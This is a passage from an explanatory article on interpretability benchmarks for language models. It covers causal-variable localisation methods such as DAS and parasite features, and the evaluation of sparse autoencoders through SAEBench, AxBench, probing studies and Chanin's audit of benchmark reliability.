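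On random pairs, the carry stays the same about half the time, so an intervention that did nothing would be right on about half of them. It would be wrong on every pair of the other type, because those always require a change. Its IIA would therefore be about 25%, which is the baseline for scores on the carry variable.

### How to pick out part of an activation

MIB compares five ways of choosing the part to swap:

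- The *full vector* baseline swaps the whole activation at one token and layer, with everything it contains.
- *Masking* learns which of the activation's raw dimensions to swap. As in circuit search, gradient descent adjusts the mask, here so that the network's output after the swap matches the causal model's.
- *Principal component analysis* (PCA) first replaces the raw dimensions with new axes, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Masking then selects among these axes.
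- An SAE supplies its dictionary of features, and masking selects among those. Mueller and colleagues used SAEs that other teams had already trained and published.
- *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the axes themselves from the causal model.

An invented example shows why the choice of axes matters. Suppose a network stores two variables, $A$ and $B$, in an activation of two numbers, $(A + B,\; A - B)$. The base input has $A = 1$ and $B = 2$, which gives $(3, -1)$, and the counterfactual has $A = 0$ and $B = 5$, which gives $(5, -5)$. Changing only $A$ to its counterfactual value should give $(2, -2)$. Swapping the first raw number instead gives $(5, -1)$, which means $A = 2$ and $B = 3$, so both variables are wrong. Because $A$ is stored along the diagonal $(1, 1)$, replacing only the base's component along that diagonal with the counterfactual's gives the correct result, $(2,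 -2)$.

DAS looks for such directions. It starts with $k$ random directions $q_1, \dots, q_k$ of length 1, all at right angles to each other, and computes

$$h' = h_b + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(q_i \cdot (h_c - h_b)\big)\, q_i$$

where $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the activations for the base and counterfactual inputs. The network runs on from $h'$. Gradient descent then turns the directions, leaving the network's own weights alone, to make the causal model's answer more likely. Researchers often describe this as rotating the activation, swapping a few coordinates and rotating back.

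DAS has an advantage in this comparison because it builds its features for the variable in question, using the same kind of intervention that the benchmark scores. PCA and SAEs produce their features without the causal model, which only helps to choose among them afterwards. Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as a ceiling for these unsupervised methods to approach.

### RAVEL and CausalGym

Two benchmarks from February 2024 had already compared some of these methods. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) tested whether a method can separate several facts about the same thing. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. For example, a city has a country, a language, a continent, a time zone, a latitude and a longitude.

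Suppose a method claims to have found where Llama2-7B represents a city's continent. The test takes that part of the activation from a sentence about Tokyo and puts it into "Paris is in the continent of". The model should now say "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The first kind of success counts towards a *Cause* score and the second towards an *Isolation* score, and the final score is the average of the two. These are the results on cities and other entities that the methods had not seen in training, and on prompts they had not seen:

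| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Masked raw dimensions | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Multi-task DAS, the team's own extension, also trains the directions to leave the other attributes unchanged. It is clearly the best method, and the others are worse than their scores suggest. An intervention that changed nothing would average about 50%, with a Cause score near zero and an Isolation score near 100%, and the first three methods in the table score below that. The SAE was also at a disadvantage because it can't reconstruct an activation exactly, and its errors may disturb the model.

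Every method had trouble isolating some attributes. The five supervised methods all struggled to separate country from language and latitude from longitude. Their training objectives differ, so this shared difficulty may mean that the model stores the attributes in each pair together, which would make a perfect score impossible.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, used 29 tasks about English grammar, nearly all adapted from a test suite that psycholinguists use. "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each method had to find a single direction that carries the difference. The score is the log odds ratio

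$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})}\cdot\frac{p'(\text{are})}{p'(\text{is})}\right)$$

where $p$ is the model's probability before the swap and $p'$ its probability after. Zero means no effect. On Pythia-1b, a language model with a billion parameters, DAS averaged 10.74 over all tasks and layers. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read the grammatical property off the activations, averaged 3.66. On this scale, 3.66 means that the swap multiplied the odds of the new word by about 39, and 10.74 means that it multiplied them by about 46,000.

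An effect that large could mean that DAS found a direction the model uses, or that it created its own way to control the model's output. The team checked with a *control task*, in which a method has to make the model produce arbitrary outputs unrelated to grammar. DAS also did well on this task. After the team adjusted for this, the probe scored higher than DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters, including 4.24 against 3.34 on Pythia-1b. The claim in the paper's abstract that DAS outperforms the other methods is true only of the unadjusted score.

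### What MIB found

MIB also tests variables in the middle of a computation. For multiple-choice questions, the causal model first computes the position of the right answer (first to fourth) and then looks up the letter printed there. Some counterfactuals change both variables so that researchers can tell them apart. For example, the base question might have options labeled A, B, C and D, with the second one right, while the counterfactual has options labeled W, X, Y and Z, with the fourth one right. If the researcher replaces the base question's position with the counterfactual's, the model should answer D, whereas replacing the letter should make it answer Z.

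The numbers below come from the version of the paper published at ICML, a machine learning conference. They are IIA percentages averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first two columns use the easy ARC science questions.

| Method | Answer position, Gemma-2 | Answer letter, Gemma-2 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 88 (94) | 56 (69) | 54 (65) |
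| Masked raw dimensions | 63 (80) | 82 (99) | 42 (56) | 47 (58) |
| Masked principal components | 64 (81) | 78 (98) | 39 (56) | 37 (56) |
| Masked SAE features | 54 (70) | 70 (89) | 42 (56) | 38 (55) |
| Full vector | 43 (74) | 63 (100) | 27 (34) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the best average in every column. The SAE features do no better than raw dimensions, and on answer position they do worse. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features, at least the ones tested, are not better units than the neurons they were meant to improve on. Other comparisons of SAEs with simple baselines suggest the same.

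The averages across layers partly reflect the models rather than the methods. A variable may not exist yet in the early layers, and the model may have already used it by the late ones, so even a perfect method could not average 100. The best-layer figures avoid this problem, but a method can score well on them without isolating the variable. The full vector reaches 100 on the answer letter because the activation in some layer contains the finished answer, and copying the whole activation is enough. Answer position is the more demanding test, and DAS has a real lead there.

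In the IOI task, Mueller and colleagues tried to separate two signals in the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small: which name is repeated and its position. They measured the squared error between the causal model's logit difference and the network's, where lower is better. DAS had an error of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name, while swapping the outputs of whole heads gave 2.45 for position and 2.82 for the name. The signals are still partly separated across whole heads, since three heads match the position best and one matches the name best.

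No method does well on the carry variable, and the published results for Gemma-2 disagree. The ICML paper reports 56 (69) for DAS, as in the table, but Arad and colleagues' report on the 2025 shared task gives 31 (35), as does Mueller and colleagues' preprint. The Llama figures are the same in all three. The preprint describes the Gemma-2 results as "at chance", while the ICML paper reports faint signs of success. Anyone who claims to beat the Gemma-2 baseline for this variable should say which published figure they are using.

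The models may add without using a carry variable, or they may have one that a set of straight directions can't capture. Later evidence doesn't settle this, but it makes a fault in the test itself less likely. *PLOT* (2026) followed MIB's design on a small recurrent network that adds binary numbers. The carries there were found with an IIA of up to 0.94 by a method that matches variables to parts of the network using optimal transport, a technique for finding the most efficient way to pair up two distributions. In language models the results are still poor. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to swap. On four-digit sums, it succeeded on 1 of 64 test pairs (1.6%) in one version of a model and 8 of 64 (12.5%) in another.

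### Non-linear maps

Only one team entered the causal-variable track of the 2025 shared task. Hirlimann and colleagues submitted two extensions of DAS that bend the activation space as well as rotating it. One adds a small MLP during training, and the other adds only a tanh function, which squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Arad and colleagues report these averages over layers:

| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With MLP |
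|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| City's country, Llama-3.1 | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| City's language, Llama-3.1 | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Answer position (MCQA), Llama-3.1 | 77 | – | 81 |
| Answer position (MCQA), Qwen-2.5 | 78 | 78 | 81 |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 | 53 | – |

The gains are large on the city data, which MIB takes from RAVEL. There is no gain on the carry, the variable that non-linear methods were supposed to help with, although the team did not enter its more flexible method there. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough map might itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model.

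The warning rests on a proof in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) that if a researcher may use any reversible map, every network matches every algorithm for the task it solves. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every possible output is reachable from some activation in each layer. Both seem roughly true of language models. The first assumption means that an activation identifies its input, so a powerful map can compute any variable from the activation and store the result in a separate coordinate. The second means that the reverse map can turn any altered set of coordinates into an activation that produces the required answer. Because the map does the computing, a perfect IIA provides no information about the network.

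The proof only shows that such maps exist, so the team also tried to train them. They used the IOI task, with a causal model whose one variable is whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. Their maps reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, which starts to learn the task around training step 3,000, the largest map was nearly perfect at every step, even before the model began to learn. The IIA of linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely.

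A researcher who allows only linear maps will miss any variable stored non-linearly, while one who allows any map will find variables that aren't there. Sutter et al. call this a dilemma because there is no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be. They compare it to an older, unresolved debate about probes, which also scored better the more complex they were.

The linear restriction has some empirical support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear "onion" form, but says that nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. If such variables are rare, a linear method misses little. But nobody has searched for them with a method that can't also find them where none exist.

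### Linear maps can be fooled too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that linear maps can also be misleading. One of its two main cases was MIB's carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B.

A *parasite feature* joins two directions that the model doesn't connect. One of them differs between inputs with and without the concept, and the other pushes the output in the required way. Here is a simplified version with two numbers. Let $d$ be 1 if a sum has a carry and 0 if not, and suppose that the model never uses $d$ to compute the tens digit. Let $s$ raise or lower the answer by that many tens, with a normal value of 0. A linear map can replace the pair $(d, s)$ with

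$$u = d \qquad w = s - d$$

For the base input 27 + 64, whose answer is 91, $d = 1$ and $s = 0$, so $u = 1$ and $w = -1$. The counterfactual 18 + 11 has no carry, so its $u$ is 0. Copying this $u$ into the base, leaving $w$ at −1 and converting back gives $d = 0$ and $s = w + d = -1$. This lowers the answer by ten to 81, as the causal model predicts. Swapping $d$ alone would have left the answer at 91, so the map created the connection between $d$ and the answer.

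The team proved that such a linear map exists whenever the two directions separate the inputs and steer the outputs cleanly enough. They proved the same for pure rotations, which DAS normally uses, but under stricter conditions. In practice, a rotation followed by an unconstrained linear map on just two coordinates controlled Llama's tens digit well in many layers where a rotation alone had failed.

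They then removed the two-dimensional space they had found in layer 20. Llama's accuracy on additions fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at 99.12% on average. If Llama needed the layer 20 space to carry the 1, it should have got many more sums wrong. The team concedes that models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama doesn't need this space to carry the 1.

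It now looks as if a method could raise its IIA on the carry by creating a connection that Llama lacks. A leaderboard that reports only IIA would not distinguish this from the "genuine progress" that Mueller and colleagues wrote would be needed to beat their baselines there. For the same reason, a high IIA may not show that the model faithfully implements the hypothesis, though it is commonly read that way, for example in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026).

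### Controls

Some of the proposed checks are easy to run. One, like CausalGym's control task, is to test whether the method also finds variables that make no sense. *Parasite Features* showed that a carry could be made to change Llama's answer by amounts other than ten, and that the gender of a subject could be made to decide whether the verb was singular or plural ("the woman next to the counter are"). If a method finds nonsensical variables as easily as the intended one, its success is weak evidence that the feature stands for the concept. Running the method on a network with random weights serves the same purpose.

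Another check is to test on new material. In the IOI experiments of Sutter, Minder and colleagues, the non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that had not appeared in training. RAVEL holds out entities for this reason. Testing on new names exposes a map that has memorised its examples, but it may not expose a parasite feature, since a direction that separates carries from non-carries can also do so for new numbers.

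For that case, the 2026 paper suggests mapping the two-dimensional space by moving an activation to many points in it and recording the model's output at each. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does compute, singular sentences already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural sentences in the plural region. For the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

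*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes a check for alignments that hold only for some inputs. It runs the interchange in both directions for every pair in a sample and groups inputs that can replace one another, so a researcher can see which inputs the causal model fits. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses successful interventions as a second measurement, not as proof of faithfulness.

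None of these controls can show that a variable is absent. The parasite feature in Llama rules out one account of where the carry is, but Llama could still store the carry in a non-linear form.

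## How are sparse autoencoders scored, and can the scores be trusted?

RAVEL and MIB test an SAE on concepts that researchers chose in advance, and on MIB the SAE features did no better than raw dimensions. But an SAE has thousands of dictionary entries, and researchers who build SAEs need to know whether a new design improves the whole dictionary. At first they mostly judged this by reconstruction error and sparsity, the two quantities in the training loss.

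### Why reconstruction and sparsity are poor guides

Researchers call the entries of an SAE's sparse code *latents*, to distinguish them from the features that the model itself uses. *L0* is the average number of latents that are active on one token, so a low L0 means a sparse code. A common measure of reconstruction is *loss recovered*. The researcher replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checks how well the model still predicts the next token. With $H^*$ for the prediction loss after this replacement, $H_{orig}$ for the intact model's loss and $H_0$ for the loss when zeros replace the activations,

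$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

A score of 1 means that the replacement did no harm, and 0 means that the reconstruction was no better than zeros.

Researchers judged most new SAE designs by whether they reconstructed activations better at the same L0. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) uses an extreme case to show why this can mislead. An SAE with unlimited latents could assign a separate latent to every activation vector. It would reconstruct them perfectly with an L0 of 1, but its dictionary would be no easier to understand than the activations themselves.

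A more practical problem is *feature absorption*. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent should activate both on the word "pig". It can instead build the mammal part into the "pig" latent and leave the "mammal" latent off for pigs. This makes the code sparser without making the reconstruction worse, but the "mammal" latent now stands for "mammal, except pigs". The exceptions can also be arbitrary. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that fires on 95% of them and misses the other 5% for no obvious reason. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate this latent would not notice the gap.

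One way around these problems is to use a model whose features are easier to guess. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024), Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs on models trained on chess and Othello games. The moves played so far determine the board position, so the team knew which facts a good dictionary should contain, such as which piece is on which square. This assumes that the model represents the board in similar terms. Ordinary text doesn't come with a comparable set of known facts, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that these measures can't be applied to general language models.

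### The eight measures in SAEBench

SAEBench replaces the missing answer key with eight imperfect measures. The first is loss recovered. The next five are:

- *Automated interpretability.* A language model (GPT-4o mini) reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description of it. A judge then uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions over 1,000 latents, and a high score means that short descriptions fit the latents well.
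- *Sparse probing.* For a concept such as "this text is in French", the researcher finds the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a simple classifier on that latent alone. There are 35 such tasks, on languages, professions, products, sentiment, programming languages and news topics. High accuracy means that single latents match concepts that people care about.
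- *Feature absorption.* The concept here is a word's first letter. A classifier trained on the model's own activations supplies a direction for each letter. The researcher finds the main latents for the letter, then measures how much of that direction comes from other latents when the main ones fail to account for all of it. SAEBench reports 1 minus this share, so a high score means that few words are missing from the main latents.
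- *Unlearning.* The researcher finds latents that often fire on biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia, and forces them to negative values whenever they fire. A high score means that the model gets many questions about dangerous biology wrong while keeping at least 99% accuracy on unrelated subjects, counting only questions it could answer before.
- *RAVEL.* This is the test from the previous section, with latents as the parts to swap. A high score means that a city's country and its language, for example, have separate latents.

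The last two measures adapt a method by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Both set latents to zero, which Karvonen and colleagues consider a stricter test than steering. Steering may change the model's behaviour by pushing only a few latents, but zeroing removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found all the latents that carry it.

*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. The researcher trains it to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. The researcher then zeroes the latents most closely tied to gender and tests the classifier on a balanced set of people. With $A_{base}$ for its accuracy before this step, $A_{abl}$ for its accuracy after it, and $A_{oracle}$ for the accuracy of a classifier that learned the profession directly,

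$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the oracle reaches 90%, the score is 0.5. A high score means that gender and profession have separate latents.

*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist. The researcher zeroes the latents that matter most for one class and measures how much accuracy each classifier loses. The score is the loss for that class's classifier minus the average loss for the others. If zeroing the dentist latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the others' by 2 on average, the score is 0.18. A high score means that different classes depend on different latents.

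For both measures, the researcher chooses how many latents to zero. SAEBench tries values up to 500 and uses 20 for its main results, which is few enough to inspect by hand.

### What the comparison of 200 SAEs found

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on activations from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs were of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 from 20 to 1,000.

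The *Matryoshka SAE* stood out. An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation using its whole dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct it using only the first few latents, and using successively larger groups that each include the previous one. This pushes general concepts into the first group. A "mammal" latent there still has to fire on pigs, even if a later group contains a "pig" latent, because the first group has to reconstruct the activation without the later latents.

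On Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. They recovered less loss than TopK and BatchTopK, two simpler designs that limit how many latents can be active. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction and sparsity would have rejected the design that did best on most of the other measures.

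Similarly, as dictionaries grew to include more latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design, but absorption got worse, and most designs also did worse on SCR. Matryoshka SAEs were the main exception, with only slightly more absorption and generally better SCR scores. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split concepts into narrower pieces, which the nested groups in Matryoshka SAEs help to prevent.

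The Matryoshka advantage often disappears above an L0 of 200, and it did not appear on SCR with Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model may represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work, which is plausible but hard to check. The designs scored very close together on sparse probing. The original ReLU design, which recovered the least loss, scored best on sparse probing with a single latent at an L0 above 200.

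The team chose not to combine the eight measures into one number because users need different things from an SAE and any weighting would be arbitrary. The measures mostly compare SAEs with one another. On several of the tasks, methods that don't use an SAE do better than any SAE.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simple alternatives on *concept detection*, which means recognising that a text involves a concept, and *steering*, which means making the model bring a concept into its answers. It tested both on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, for eight tasks in all. The 500 concepts for each task came from published descriptions of SAE latents, so the SAEs already had a latent labelled for each one.

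The methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contained it. The simplest method, *difference-in-means*, averages the activations for each half and subtracts:

$$w = \text{mean}(h^+) - \text{mean}(h^-)$$

Here $h^+$ are activations from texts with the concept and $h^-$ are activations from texts without it. The researcher detects the concept by measuring how far a new activation extends along $w$, and steers the model by adding a multiple of $w$ to its activations.

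The detection test included difficult negatives, in which a related word appears in a different sense. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method steered it towards the concept. A language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. For each concept, five instructions were used to choose the steering strength and another five to compute the score.

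Prompting, or telling the model to include the concept, steered best, followed by finetuning. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection, and the SAEs did worse than it at both steering and detection. ReFT-r1, a new method from the same team that learns one direction per concept from the labelled examples, was competitive on both. This suggests that changing activations can work well when the direction is good.

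The SAEs may have done badly because their labels were wrong. A language model had labelled each latent after seeing texts that activate it, but a latent that activates on a concept may not produce that concept when turned up. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this by relabelling latents with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for latents whose firing matched a tag, discarded those that seemed unlikely to affect the output, kept up to 50 of the best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each one. These latents steered Gemma-2-9B almost as well as LoRA, a common form of finetuning, but less well than prompting.

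This is, as Jørgensen and Hansen say, a partial rebuttal. It shows that SAEs contain some latents that steer well and that automatic labelling misses them. But choosing the best matches from a large set is easier than AxBench's task, where the user names the concept first. The new procedure also needs labelled data, and SAEs had been attractive partly because they didn't need any. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting is an unfair comparison, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection matters for judging how well an SAE describes the model, but not for choosing a way to control the model.

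### Probing on 113 datasets

Probing should have suited SAEs better. If latents correspond to concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should need fewer examples than one trained on thousands of raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball, mainly using activations from Gemma-2-9B.

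Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. The baseline probes applied five standard methods, including ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network, to the raw activations.

With so many SAEs and settings to try, one of them will beat the baseline on a given dataset by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this problem with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines to choose from and once with the SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the average test score.

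It didn't. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The team then made the problems harder in ways that might favour SAEs:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They made one class as rare as 5%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They changed the kind of text between training and testing, on eight datasets.

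In the last two cases, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. On average, the SAE probes brought no improvement in any of the four cases.

In one failure with a clear cause, the task was to recognise the phrase "living room", with English text for training and French text for testing. The best latent scored 0.99 on English and 0.64 on French, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the team tried the phrase in other languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one at all. Although its label was "mentions of living rooms", it largely detected the two English words.

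The team also found that most of the apparent advantage of SAE probes in earlier work came from comparing them with a weaker baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used every token in a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last one. SAE probes on the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use all tokens and the baselines still used only the last, but fell to 8.7% when the baselines could use all tokens too, through a simple attention mechanism.

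SAEs were sometimes useful for exploring data. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences that a well-known grammar dataset labels as correct, and the combined vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. Logistic regression also found these errors, but the latent was clearly more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues stress that probing is only one use of SAEs, and that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help only a little. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results when it gave SAE research a lower priority in 2025.

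### Artificial activations with a known dictionary

These comparisons show that SAEs do worse than expected, but not why. The SAEs may fail to find the model's features, or the model may not have the kind of features that SAEs are designed to find. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) separates these possibilities by training SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, without a language model. Each feature is a direction $d_i$ in a space of only 768 dimensions, so the features are in superposition.

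They generate each activation vector in four steps:

1. Decide at random which features fire. The most common has a base probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and some features tend to fire together.
2. Apply a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 form 128 family trees in which each parent has four children. A child can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and only one child of the same parent can fire at a time.
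3. Give each firing feature a strength $c_i$. A child's strength also depends on its parent's.
4. Add everything up, with a constant $b$:

$$a = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b$$

On average 34 features are active in each vector. The SAE sees only the vectors $a$, and has to work out the directions.

The benchmark scores recovery in two ways. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) compares directions. It pairs each of the SAE's dictionary columns with a different true direction, choosing the pairs that match best overall, and averages their cosine similarities. The *F1 score* compares when features and their latents fire. Suppose a feature fires 100 times, and its latent fires on 80 of those times and on 20 others. Precision, the share of the latent's firings that coincide with the feature's, is 80%. Recall, the share of the feature's firings that coincide with the latent's, is also 80%. F1 is the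 harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.8.

Matryoshka SAEs again had the best latents by both scores, with a top F1 of about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. This supports the SAEBench result in a setting where the true features are known. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their latents one after another, had the best reconstruction but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, the Matching Pursuit SAE's reconstruction improved while its latents matched the true features less well. It was using accidental overlaps between features to reconstruct the activations.

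Logistic regression on the same activations reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the SAEs missed some of the information that a linear classifier could extract. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs and their training are the limiting factor, rather than the idea that features are directions.

That goes a little too far. The experiment shows that SAEs fall short even when features are directions, but it can't show that features are directions in a real model. The regression also used labels, which the SAEs did not have. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so they could not recover every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because real models probably also have more features than any SAE has latents.

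The benchmark assumes that every feature is a linear direction and that simple trees and correlations adequately represent how concepts relate. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap, so the settings are guesses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso worry most about properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include. They describe the benchmark as a lower bound, meaning that an SAE that fails in this favourable setting is unlikely to work on a language model. Success on the benchmark would be weaker evidence that an SAE will work on a language model.

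### Chanin's audit

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses a known dictionary to check six of SAEBench's tests. Chanin is also a co-author of SAEBench. He left out the absorption test, which diagnoses one specific fault, and the unlearning test, which needs a different kind of model. He included a probing test that was added after SAEBench was published and is based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

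He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, so any difference between runs is noise. The last column below shows how far apart two SAEs have to score, with one run each, before the difference is statistically significant.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | As share of average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
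| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

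TPP scores with 50 latents varied by 23%, and two SAEs would have to differ by almost the whole average score to be distinguishable. The percentage is high partly because the scores are small. SCR with 500 latents is just as noisy in absolute terms.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 27 points during training. Scores that measure quality should rise as training goes on, and most did. Over training, TPP rose when he zeroed up to 10 latents but fell for all four SAEs when he zeroed 50 or more. SCR also fell for all four at 50 or more, and for both BatchTopK SAEs at 10.

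A score can fall even when the test works. For example, an SAE could learn to rebuild activations more accurately while splitting its concepts over more latents, and a test that zeroes a fixed number of latents would correctly show a decline. To tell whether this had happened, Chanin needed SAEs of known quality.

He used 35 SAEs trained on the SynthSAEBench data and artificial versions of three tests. In sparse probing, for example, he replaced the question "is this text in French?" with "is feature 1,347 firing?" or a question about a combination of several features. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's score and the MCC, where +1 means that both rank the SAEs in the same order and 0 means no relation.

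| Test | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations (1, 4, 16) | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores agree fairly well with the answer key. SCR scores do too when the researcher zeroes 10 latents, but with 500, SCR tends to rank better SAEs lower. Even at 10, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR's correlation with the answer key at 10 latents also ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when he changed how often or how strongly the artificial features fired, though each of those checks used only five trained SAEs.

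The evidence on TPP is more mixed than Chanin's verdict suggests. With 10 latents, TPP has no relation to the MCC, but with 500, where it fell during training, their correlation is +0.60. Its correlation with F1, however, is negative at every setting in the table. TPP also follows the MCC more closely for rare features that the SAE is too small to have learned than for those it should have learned. So TPP doesn't simply measure how well the latents match the features being tested.

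Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The case for this is strong for TPP and for SCR with many latents. It is weaker for SCR with 20 latents, the setting behind SAEBench's main results, because the artificial data still showed a positive correlation in that range. Karvonen and colleagues had listed SCR among the measures with the clearest differences between designs, with gaps of 30% to 40%, far larger than the noise between reruns. Dropping SCR and TPP weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, but RAVEL, sparse probing and the artificial dictionary also favour the design.

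### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than a Matryoshka SAE and a ReLU SAE. To imitate this, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested groups sampled at each training step. He trained each version three times from different random starting points. He then worked out how much of the variation in each score came from the number of groups, how much from the starting point, and how much from fluctuations during training.

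Only 7 of 34 scores clearly separated the versions, meaning that the setting explained over a fifth of the variation. Pure noise would pass that bar less than once in a thousand times. Four of the seven belong to SAEBench's basic reconstruction measures, the kind of score that the suite was supposed to improve on. The other three were the 113-dataset probing test with one latent, the same test with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. With SCR or TPP at 10 latents, each of the three starting points gave a different winner. (That happens by chance about 38% of the time, so it is weak evidence alone.)

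When the SAEs were very different, the tests broadly agreed on how to rank them, with an average correlation of +0.44, compared with +0.08 for the four similar versions. Those four may be about equally good, in which case a test that fails to separate them is right. Chanin can't rule this out without an answer key for Gemma. Even so, a researcher who has run a test once still can't tell whether a small gain is real.

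### The most reliable test

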